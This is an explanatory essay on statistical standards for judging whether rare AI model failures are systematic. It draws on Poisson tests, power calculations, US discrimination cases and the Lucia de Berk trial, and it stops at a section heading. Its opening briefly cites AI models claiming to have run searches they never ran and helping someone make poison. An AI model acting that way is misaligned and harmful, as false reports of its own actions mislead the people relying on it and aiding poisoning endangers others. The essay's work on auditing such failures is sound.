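# Statistical Standards of Evidence for Rare, Systematic Misbehavior in Deployed AI Models

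## What has to be shown and the statistics it takes

Companies that release AI models, such as the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, know that some of the output will be harmful. A model may invent a fact, claim to have run a search it never ran, or help someone make a poison. Statistical standards of evidence are the rules a company, regulator, court or outside researcher uses to decide whether a set of such outputs shows a real tendency in the model or only the accidents that any system produces in heavy use. Judges, drug regulators and medical statisticians developed such standards for hiring decisions, side effects and hospital deaths well before anyone needed them for AI.

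*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set holds hundreds or thousands. A failure with a probability of one in a million per turn (one reply by the model) will happen about a thousand times in a billion turns. A file of all thousand transcripts would look alarming, but the rate would still be one in a million. The file also couldn't show whether the model fails more often than its predecessor, because it would include neither a count of the turns that went well nor any data from the predecessor.

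*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter written for US judges, makes this point about anecdotal reports in general. Some children who live near power lines develop leukemia, but so do some who live far from them, and only a comparison of the two rates could reveal an association. Kaye and Stern still consider anecdotes useful, mostly as a source of questions to investigate.

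### Three meanings of "systematic"

People who call a failure systematic may be making any of three claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

People who call a failure systematic may mean that it happens more often than a base rate, which is either how often it happens when nothing is wrong or how often it happened with the earlier model. They may mean that it is concentrated in some kind of user or input, such as Spanish speakers or questions about medication. Or they may mean that it is reproducible, so that the same input repeatedly triggers it.

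Two models can misbehave equally often even if only one does so systematically. Suppose model A has a 1-in-10,000 chance of misbehaving on any input, while model B always misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 of the inputs it receives and never on the rest. Both misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 turns on average. If each input is a fresh random draw and runs only once, their failure counts follow exactly the same distribution, so counting failures cannot distinguish the models. Rerunning one failing input 100 times can, because model A has a 99% chance of producing no failures in those reruns and model B will fail in every one.

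Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behavior, and a model's "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, a query counts only if it produces the behavior more than half the time, so model B has a behavior frequency of 1 in 10,000 and model A has a frequency of zero.

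Concentration needs a different comparison again. Suppose an auditor has 20 confirmed failures, and 10 of them come from a group of users who account for a tenth of all turns. An even spread would put about 2 there, and chance alone would put 10 or more there about 7 times in a million. This could be true while the overall rate is no higher than it ever was. (It also matters whether the auditor named the group beforehand or went looking for the worst one afterwards.)

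Reproducibility takes the least data of the three to establish, since a handful of reruns may be enough. Those reruns provide little evidence of how many users will ever send the input. Establishing an elevated rate usually takes far more data, and most of the calculations below are about how much.

### Counts, chance and the two kinds of error

Suppose a misbehavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 turns with an old model, and someone suspects that it occurs in 20 of every 100,000 with the new one. Real rates can be similar. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured hateful content at 17.8 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 39.0 with its successor, GPT-5.4. Violent content rose from 11.4 to 13.7.

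Suppose an inspector reads 20,000 turns from the new model. If nothing has changed, the expected number of failures is 20,000 × 0.0001 = 2. The actual number will vary, and the binomial distribution describes how. For n independent turns, each with failure probability p, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k turns fail. When n is large and p is small, a simpler formula, the Poisson distribution, gives practically the same answer using only the expected count λ = np:

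e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Both formulas give a 13.5% chance of zero failures in the inspector's sample. The standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in a count, is √(np(1 − p)). For rare events, this is close to the square root of the expected count. Here it is √2, or about 1.4, so an inspector who expects 2 failures should not be surprised to see 3 or none.

| Failures in 20,000 turns | Chance if the rate is 10 per 100,000 | Chance if the rate is 20 per 100,000 |
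|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 11% |

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, which here is that the rate is still no higher than 10 per 100,000. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Five failures give a p-value of 5.3%, and six give 1.7%. An inspector who follows the common convention of rejecting the null hypothesis when p is below 5% therefore needs at least six failures.

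That inspector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its probability is 1.7%, as shown in the middle column. A missed signal means failing to reject the null hypothesis when the rate has doubled, and its probability is 79%. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists, so the inspector's power to detect a doubling is 21%. Kaye and Stern would call a non-significant result from such a weak test inconclusive rather than negative. A company that read 20,000 turns, found four failures and announced that the new model was no worse would be mistaking an inconclusive result for a negative one.

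The p-value is also easy to misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Kaye and Stern collect examples of American courts making this mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicions about AI models are correct, and each suspicion is tested at the 5% level with 80% power. The tests will confirm 40 of the 50 correct suspicions and about 48 of the 950 incorrect ones, so more than half of the significant findings will be wrong.

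Testing many categories at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.4. If none had changed and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Testing one category repeatedly as data arrive increases false alarms too.

Even a tiny p-value rules out only chance. Kaye and Stern describe an insurance case in which the Mapes Casino showed that its craps tables had won 6% over 18 months instead of the expected 20%. Something was clearly wrong, and the casino blamed certain employees, but the court noted that other kinds of cheating could have produced the same shortfall. With an AI model, the rival explanations might be a change in who uses it, new instructions from the developer, or a fault in the grader, the model that labels outputs as misbehavior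 or not.

The formulas also assume that turns are independent, but turns within the same conversation are not. If every bad conversation contains three bad turns, the variance of the count is three times the Poisson figure, so every sample size below would triple. Counting conversations instead of turns avoids most of this increase.

### What zero failures can show

Sometimes the inspector finds nothing. The rate could still be above zero, and the useful question is how high it could be without making an empty sample surprising. The probability of no failures in n turns is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

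(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The exact solution, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials, is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 30 patients, the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. With thousands of turns, the difference is negligible.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that a drug can still cause a side effect that did not appear in its trials. It also notes that the official frequency of such a side effect can be higher than the true one, because the official figure is based on the upper limit.

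Read the other way round, the rule gives the number of turns needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once.

| True rate | Turns for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Expected failures in a billion turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |

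Most samples are too small for the last row. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that a run of a million samples is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 10%. Even then, one sighting proves only that the failure is possible, and showing that its rate has increased takes much more evidence.

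### How many turns it takes to detect a doubling

In the example of 10 against 20 per 100,000, we can first assume that the old rate is known exactly, perhaps from a very long record. The comparison then takes a binomial or Poisson calculation. Drug-safety assessors face the same problem when they compare cases of an illness among a drug's users with the illness's background rate, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the same calculation.

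In n turns the old rate produces 0.0001n failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01√n. The doubled rate produces 0.0002n, with a standard deviation of 0.0141√n. On the normal curve, which approximates both distributions, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The alarm line for a one-sided 5% test therefore sits at 0.0001n + 1.645 × 0.01√n. For 80% power, the expected count under the doubled rate has to stand 0.842 of its own standard deviations above that line:

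0.0002n − 0.842 × 0.0141√n = 0.0001n + 1.645 × 0.01√n

Collecting terms gives √n ≈ 284, so n is about 80,000 turns. At that sample size, the test has to distinguish an expected 8 failures from an expected 16.

The normal approximation is slightly inaccurate with counts this small. It places the alarm line at 13 failures, but the exact Poisson probability of 13 or more when 8 are expected is 6.4%, which is over the limit. Moving the line to 14 cuts the false-alarm rate to 3.4% and the power to 73%. An exact test with 80% power needs about 91,000 turns and an alarm line of 15. *Exact group sequential designs for two-arm experiments with Poisson distributed outcome variables* reports similar results in a related setting, where the normal approximation often comes close to its stated error rates but only the exact calculation guarantees them.

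Usually nobody knows the old rate exactly. If an auditor must estimate it from a sample of the old model's turns, as large as the sample from the new one, chance variation enters on both sides. The variance of the difference between the two counts is the sum of their variances, 0.0001n + 0.0002n, which makes the standard deviation 0.0173√n. (Under the null hypothesis the test uses the pooled rate of 15 per 100,000 for both models, and the sum comes out the same.) The condition becomes

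0.0001n = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0173√n,

and n is about 185,000 turns per model, or 370,000 in all. The general formula for comparing two proportions in *The weakness of fragility index exposed* gives the same figure. An exact test treats each failure as a coin toss between the two models, with equal odds under the null hypothesis, and needs roughly 205,000 turns per model.

These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test, which also looks for a decrease, requires about 235,000 turns per model under the Poisson formula in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*. Kaye and Stern report that statisticians regard a one-sided result at the 5% level as weak evidence, and that this is the weakest standard commonly used in the technical literature.

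A developer with the old model's logs needs fewer turns from the new model than the equal-sample figure. A million labeled turns at the old rate would yield about 100 failures, give or take 10, and the number of turns needed from the new model would drop most of the way back towards 80,000. An outside researcher without logs can't reduce the number this way.

In a very large sample, by contrast, even a small increase can be statistically significant. In a billion turns, the old rate produces 100,000 failures with a standard deviation of about 316. A rise from 10 to 10.1 per 100,000 would add 1,000 failures, more than three standard deviations, and easily pass the test. Few people would withdraw a model over a 1% relative increase. Kaye and Stern distinguish statistical from practical significance for cases like this one, and suggest looking at the effect's size and margin of error as well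 as the p-value.

### The threshold depends on the decision

Kaye and Stern call the 5% and 1% significance levels "simply common conventions". There is no mathematical reason to prefer them for AI models, so whoever sets a threshold has to consider its consequences. An unnecessary investigation takes some staff time. Withdrawing a sound model deprives users of a useful product, and a wrong finding of liability punishes a company for something it did not do. But each missed signal leaves people exposed to the harm for longer.

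If F is the loss from acting needlessly and M is the loss from failing to act on a real problem, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeds F/(F + M). For example, if missing a problem is nine times as bad as investigating needlessly, an investigation is worthwhile above a probability of 10%. If withdrawing a model needlessly is as bad as failing to withdraw one with a real problem, withdrawing it is worthwhile above 50%.

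Calculating such a probability requires an estimate of how plausible the problem was before the data came in. The p-value doesn't provide one, and frequentist statistics, the school that significance tests come from, assigns no probabilities to hypotheses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten suspicions of this kind is right, and that the true rate is either still 10 per 100,000 turns or has doubled to 20. An auditor finds 14 failures in 80,000 turns, with a p-value of 3.4%. That count is about 5.5 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the old one, which raises the probability of a doubling from 10% to 38%. That is ample reason to investigate but, given the costs above, not enough to justify withdrawal. Twenty failures would raise the probability to more than 97%. If only one suspicion in a hundred were right, the probability would be 5% after 14 failures and 78% after 20.

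The choice of error rates also changes the amount of data an auditor must collect. These are normal-approximation figures for the same doubling.

| False-alarm rate | Power | Turns, old rate known | Turns per model, old rate estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 41,000 | 85,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 80,000 | 185,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 158,000 | 325,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 124,000 | 301,000 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 183,000 | 464,000 |

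A team that only wants to know where to look next could reasonably use the top row. Someone trying to hold a company liable might want the bottom row, plus evidence about the cause.

Legal burdens of proof do not translate directly into these numbers. Some commentators have proposed equalizing the chances of a false alarm and a missed signal to match the civil standard of "more probable than not". Kaye and Stern reject this because the two error rates are not the probabilities of the two hypotheses.

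They also cite *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court accepted evidence for one purpose that would have failed for another. The Court held that reports of adverse events, combined with other information, could matter enough to a reasonable investor that a company had to disclose them. It also observed that the mere existence of such reports does not by itself indicate whether the drug caused the events.

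## The two-or-three-standard-deviations rule in US discrimination cases

Courts that hear discrimination claims often have the same difficulty as inspectors of AI output, because any single decision may have an innocent explanation and only the number of such decisions looks suspicious. The US Supreme Court began to measure such numbers in standard deviations in 1977, in a case about grand juries, the panels that decide whether to charge someone with a crime. Lower courts have used the method since.

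### Castaneda v. Partida

In 1972, a grand jury in Hidalgo County, Texas, indicted Rodrigo Partida for burglary with intent to rape. After his conviction, Partida, who was Mexican-American, argued that the county discriminated against Mexican-Americans when it chose grand jurors. A judge appointed a few commissioners, who drew up each list of about 20 names largely as they saw fit. According to the opinion in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years (39%) had Spanish surnames, compared with 79.1% of the county's population.

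In a footnote, the Court worked out what a random draw would have produced, using the binomial distribution:

Expected number = np = 870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

Standard deviation = √(np(1 − p)) = √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

Gap = (688 − 339) / 12 ≈ 29 standard deviations

The Court put the probability of such a gap at less than 1 in 10^140. It added that, as a general rule for large samples, if the observed number differs from the expected number by more than two or three standard deviations, the hypothesis of a random draw "would be suspect to a social scientist".

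The phrase "two or three" allows very different thresholds. On the normal curve, chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations, in either direction, 4.6% of the time. It produces a gap of more than three 0.27% of the time, about a seventeenth as often. The Court did not need to choose between them because the gap in its case was 29 standard deviations.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting, objected to the 79.1% benchmark. He wanted a comparison with people eligible to serve, which would leave out children and people who could not read. The majority replied that Mexican-Americans made up 65% of residents over 25 with some schooling, and that even with this benchmark, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10^50. By the same formula, the benchmark would have to fall to about 42% before the 339 Mexican-Americans summoned came within two standard deviations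 of the expected number. The majority also checked the two and a half years under the judge who appointed the commissioners in Partida's case. In that period, 100 of the 220 people summoned were Mexican-American, more than 12 standard deviations below the 174 expected from a random draw.

### What the finding did

The Court ruled for Partida, 5–4. It held that the disparity and the commissioners' wide discretion together made a prima facie case, meaning one that wins unless the other side rebuts it. Texas then had to dispel the inference of intentional discrimination, but it offered almost no evidence. The judge testified about appointing and instructing the commissioners, but the State never called the commissioners, although only they could have explained their choices. A lower court had reasoned that Mexican-Americans held many of the county's elected offices and would not discriminate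 against their own group. Three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American, but the majority refused to presume from this that they had not discriminated.

Justice Lewis Powell objected that ruling out chance did not establish intentional discrimination, and he thought neutral causes were more likely. His logic is right, and the majority did not claim that 29 standard deviations proved intent. It also relied on the State's silence, because a large disparity called for an explanation and the State, which was best placed to give one, had not done so.

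A similar rule would suit AI developers because they hold the logs, the earlier models and the records of what changed between versions. If an outside researcher found a large excess of failures, the developer would have to respond, even without proof of the cause. The developer could attribute the excess to a change in its users or a fault in the grader, but it would have to provide evidence.

### Compared with whom?

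Later in 1977 the Court decided a case in which the choice of comparison group mattered far more. The Hazelwood School District, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The US government accused the district of a "pattern or practice" of discrimination and compared its hiring with the teaching workforce of St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis, which was 15.4% Black. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its own teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the share was 5.7%.

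The opinion in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) gives the gaps only as "more than six" and "less than two" standard deviations, so the exact figures come from the *Castaneda* formula. The table also includes Hazelwood's pupils, whom the trial court used as its comparison group. It also includes a 10% benchmark, which is the Black share of teachers that Justice John Paul Stevens reported for some other districts in the county.

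| Comparison group | Black share | Expected among 405 hires | Standard deviation | Where 15 hires falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | 3.0 | 1.9 above |
| Teachers in the county without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 below |
| Teachers in some other county districts | 10% | 41 | 6.0 | 4.2 below |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 below |

The same 15 hires can therefore look like mild favoritism towards Black teachers, an ordinary fluctuation or overwhelming evidence against the district. The Court ruled out the comparison with pupils, since pupils don't apply for teaching jobs. It left the trial court to choose between 5.7%, 15.4% and something in between. Among other things, the trial court was to consider whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood. By the same formula, the shortfall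 passes two standard deviations if the benchmark rises only slightly, from 5.7% to just over 6.1%, and three if it exceeds about 7.7%.

Stevens thought the government had already won. He argued that the city belonged in the comparison because a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired had been living there. Even with the city excluded, a law clerk had calculated only about a 5% chance that random hiring would produce so large a shortfall. Stevens and Justice William Brennan both pointed out that a gap of 1.7 standard deviations did not clear the district, because it was weak evidence of discrimination and Hazelwood needed evidence against it.

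The Court also considered when teachers were hired. In the 1973 school year, 22 of Hazelwood's 1,231 teachers were Black, more than five standard deviations below even the 5.7% benchmark. But most of the staff had joined before March 1972, when Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, first applied to public employers. The Court said Hazelwood must have a chance to show that earlier hiring explained the gap. An auditor who counts failures from before a model's latest update would be mixing periods in the same way.

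AI auditors also have to choose a comparison group. Suppose a new model produces 40 failures in 200,000 turns. The old model's rate of 10 per 100,000 predicts 20, so the excess is about 4.5 standard deviations. But if the new model has attracted people who ask riskier questions, the old model might have failed in 17 of every 100,000 of their turns. That rate predicts 34 failures, and the excess falls to about one standard deviation. An auditor with access to both models could check by running the old model on a sample of the new model's traffic. The nearest equivalent in *Hazelwood* would have been a record of everyone who applied for the jobs, which the Court said would be very relevant if available.

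### The four-fifths rule

*Castaneda* and *Hazelwood* were about intentional discrimination, but a claim of disparate impact does not require intent. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* traces disparate impact to the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for internal promotions. The requirements kept most Black employees out of better jobs, although the company had not adopted them for that purpose.

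Federal guidelines from 1978 include a quick check for disparate impact. A group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails the check.

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but a shortfall of women at least that large would occur about a third of the time by chance. With large samples, the rule requires a larger gap than a significance test does, since a gap can be many standard deviations wide and still leave a ratio above 0.8. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984) describes the federal standard as "somewhat stricter" for this kind of comparison.

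The four-fifths rule does little to detect increases in rare harms. In the running example, the share of turns without the misbehavior falls from 99.99% with the old model to 99.98% with the new one. The ratio of these shares is 0.9999, so the new model passes easily even though the rate of misbehavior has doubled. To fail, it would have to misbehave in more than 20,000 of every 100,000 turns, about 2,000 times the old rate. Comparing the misbehavior rates directly gives a ratio of 2, which reflects the doubling. With rare events, though, that ratio is unstable in small samples, so it needs a significance test or a confidence interval.

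A ratio for a whole population can also hide harm to part of it. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found AI hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### Size and confidence

Few courts see a gap as large as the 29 standard deviations in *Castaneda*. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the *Castaneda* formula to jury selection in Louisiana. Of the 670 people summoned, 79 were Black, compared with 93 expected from a random draw. Of the 192 actual jurors, 17 were Black, compared with 27 expected. The court calculated gaps of 1.56 and 2 standard deviations, respectively. When gaps are this close to the threshold, the choice of threshold and of which stage to measure matters a great deal.

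In *Paige v. California* (2007), officers challenging promotion tests at the California Highway Patrol lost despite a disparity of 2.18 standard deviations. The trial court had rejected that figure as insufficient, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called "clear error". Both sides' experts had accepted a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations, the two-sided 5% level, and nothing in the record justified a higher one. The State still won because the trial court had also found the plaintiffs' data and methods unreliable. Among other faults, their expert had used records that miscoded applicants' race. The ruling does not bind later courts, but in it the court distinguished intent from disparate impact, and said a court may require a larger disparity to infer intent.

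Errors in labeling people can defeat a discrimination case, however many standard deviations the disparity spans. In July 2026 a court upheld the dismissal of a bias suit against the technology company Infosys because of the work of an expert who had sorted people by surname, according to Human Resources Director's *Court upholds dismissal of Infosys bias case over flawed expert* (2026). *Castaneda* also relied on surnames, but with 349 people missing from the lists, a few wrong labels could hardly have changed the result. A few wrong labels can change the result when the count is of rare AI failures. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, it adds 10 false failures to every 100,000 turns, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 looks like 20.

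The courts also disagree about whether a disparity has to be large as well as unlikely to have arisen by chance. *Disparate Statistics* (Tobia, 2017) contrasts two appeals court decisions. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which concerned a police drug test that used hair samples, a one-percentage-point difference was enough for a prima facie case. In *Frazier v. Garrison* (1993), another court had dismissed a 4.5-point difference as trivial. By one count, six of the regional appeals courts endorse a requirement of "practical significance" at the prima facie stage, three oppose it and three have no clear position.

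Tobia thinks the count may exaggerate the split, because judges use "practical significance" to mean both confidence (how well the statistics support the claim that a real disparity exists) and magnitude (whether the disparity is large enough to matter legally). Some of the six courts may have meant only confidence. Answering one question does not settle the other, since the evidence can be strong for a tiny disparity and weak for a huge one.

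Tobia argues that courts should not require a disparity to reach a minimum size before they find a disparate impact. After that finding, the employer can defend its practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can then propose a less discriminatory alternative. Tobia would let size count in the employer's defense, where a court weighs the harm against the reasons for it. This argument is good for a lawsuit with those later stages. An automatic alarm on an AI model may have no later stage at which anyone weighs the harm, in which case size has to be part of the test that triggers the alarm.

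### The rule in the running example

The *Castaneda* rule is easy to apply to the suspected doubling from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 turns. In n turns the expected excess, measured in standard deviations under the old rate, is

0.0001n / 0.01√n = 0.01√n

The difference reaches two standard deviations at 40,000 turns, where the expected number of failures is 4 at the old rate and 8 at the doubled rate. It reaches three at 90,000 turns, where the expected numbers are 9 and 18.

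These are averages, so an auditor with a sample of either size would miss the doubling about half the time. In 40,000 turns, a count more than two standard deviations above expectation means at least 9 failures, and the doubled rate produces that many only 41% of the time. To detect the doubling 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 102,000 turns with a threshold of two standard deviations and 176,000 with a threshold of three.

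The Court limited its rule to large samples. When failures are rare, the expected number of failures must also be large. With 90,000 turns and 9 expected failures, chance produces a count more than three standard deviations above expectation about 0.24% of the time, nearly twice what the normal curve predicts.

With a large enough sample, though, even a trivial increase passes the threshold. If the rate rises by a fraction r, the expected excess is r√(np) standard deviations.

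| Rise over the old rate | New rate per 100,000 turns | Turns to reach two standard deviations | Turns to reach three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| 50% | 15 | 160,000 | 360,000 |
| 10% | 11 | 4 million | 9 million |
| 2% | 10.2 | 100 million | 225 million |
| 1% | 10.1 | 400 million | 900 million |

At 100 million turns, a rise of only 2% reaches two standard deviations. A large AI company could collect that many turns in a day, and small changes in its users or its grader will nearly always move a rate by a percent or two. An alarm set at two standard deviations would therefore go off constantly.

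Large samples therefore also need a minimum effect size, which an auditor can build into the null hypothesis. Suppose a company and its regulator agree to ignore any rise of less than a fifth. The auditor then tests whether the rate exceeds 12 per 100,000 instead of 10. The test would no longer flag 10,200 failures in 100 million turns, because the new null hypothesis allows for 12,000. It could still detect a doubling of the original rate, but the expected excess would take 75,000 turns to reach two standard deviations instead of 40,000.

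No formula gives the minimum. In a billion turns, a 2% rise adds 2,000 failures. That might be acceptable if the failures are misquoted train times, but probably not if they are instructions for self-harm.

### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had earlier supported a job applicant's suit against the software company Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the EEOC cited its own guidance on adverse impact and AI in supporting the suit, and later deleted that guidance.

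The order did not change the statute. Congress wrote the three-stage test into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and private plaintiffs can still use it. The law firm Pinto Brown calls disparate impact "still a viable method of proving discrimination" in *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. Some states and cities have added their own rules. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, carries fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation.

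*Mobley v. Workday* may show how courts will apply the older statistics to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. The court's July 2024 order (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024) describes one application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected within the hour. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. The judge's reasoning, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, relied on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions" and on the allegation that Workday had trained its tools on biased data.

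The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is an offer for about 7.6% of applications. If each of Mobley's applications had independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700.

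This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One person's applications all carry the same employment history, so they are not independent. Among millions of applicants, some will have such a run of rejections by bad luck, and they are the most likely to sue. There is also no comparison group to show whether younger or white applicants with similar qualifications did any better. The run of rejections was enough in 2024 because a plaintiff at that stage needs only a plausible claim and does not yet have to make a prima facie case.

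Since then, the parties have mostly fought over who can get the data for a proper comparison. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. A year later a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the judge also refused to make Workday produce the employers' applicant data, which Workday stores but does not control. Workday had to produce the demographic records of its own workforce that it files with the government, because it uses the same tools. The judge remarked that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value", according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026).

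In July 2026 the court again declined to order production of the applicant data. It has also put off deciding whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or from the criteria employers chose (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*).

Workday is now using the gaps in the data as a defense. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two November 10 filings in which the company argued that the plaintiffs' expert had offered no opinion on causation and had not analyzed age, because the available data did not include it. Workday also pointed out that the applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

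These statements are poor evidence for comparing employers with and without the feature. They come from people who joined the suit because employers had turned them down, so they would describe rejection and silence at both sets of employers even if the feature had made rejection much more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets.

The court will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the case can continue on behalf of large groups. No judge in the case has yet ruled on a disparity measured in standard deviations. If the applicants obtain the data, they are unlikely to have trouble showing a disparity of two standard deviations. If half of the 356 million applications in 2024 came from people aged 40 and over, a gap of 0.006 percentage points between the offer rates of older and younger applicants would be enough. The case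 is in the Ninth Circuit, one of six that reportedly require practical significance, so Workday could concede that such a gap was real and still argue that it was too small to matter.

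## The conviction and acquittal of Lucia de Berk

The Dutch hospitals that investigated the nurse Lucia de Berk chose which deaths and emergencies to count after they had begun to suspect her, whereas the data in *Castaneda* came from the county's own lists of whom it had summoned, which nobody could edit to suit a theory. At de Berk's trial, the court heard that the probability of so many incidents occurring in her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million.

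The investigation began in 2001, after a baby died unexpectedly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague while De Berk was on duty. Staff looked for earlier deaths and resuscitations there and at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked in 1997. In March 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. An appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven in 2004. After the Supreme Court reopened the case, judges in Arnhem acquitted her in April 2010 and found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten incidents, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010). The Independent's *Apology for nurse jailed for murdering seven patients* reported that the attorney general apologized and said prosecutors had relied on experts who turned out to be wrong.

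### How the court's expert got one in 342 million

The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether chance could explain De Berk's presence at so many incidents. Elffers (2002), in *Distribution of incidents of resuscitation and death in the Juliana Kinderziekenhuis*, decided against a comparison with other hospitals, because their patients and care might differ. He took the number of incidents on each ward as given and asked how often a random allocation to shifts would put as many in De Berk's. If a ward has N shifts and I incidents, and a nurse works S of the shifts, the chance that exactly L incidents fall in her shifts is

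C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) / C(N, I).

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and it needs no base rate. The counts below come from *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010). The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
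| Juliana | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the Juliana probability by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because the cluster itself had drawn attention to De Berk. That gave about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three wards' probabilities and got 1 in 342 million.

A product of p-values is not a p-value. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a nurse with an average record on each of 100 wards. Her p-value on each ward is about one half, so the product is about one half to the power of 100, which looks like overwhelming evidence against her. With 20 wards it would already be about one in a million. The product shrinks with each ward, so a nurse would look guiltier every time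 she changed jobs.

Statisticians have a standard correction, Fisher's method. If the product of three independent p-values is x, the combined p-value is

x × (1 − ln x + (ln x)² / 2),

which turns 1 in 342 million into about 1 in 1.6 million. The multiplication therefore exaggerated the evidence roughly 200-fold, but correcting it would hardly have reassured a judge. The worse faults were in the counts and in what Elffers assumed about nurses.

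### Counting incidents after choosing a suspect

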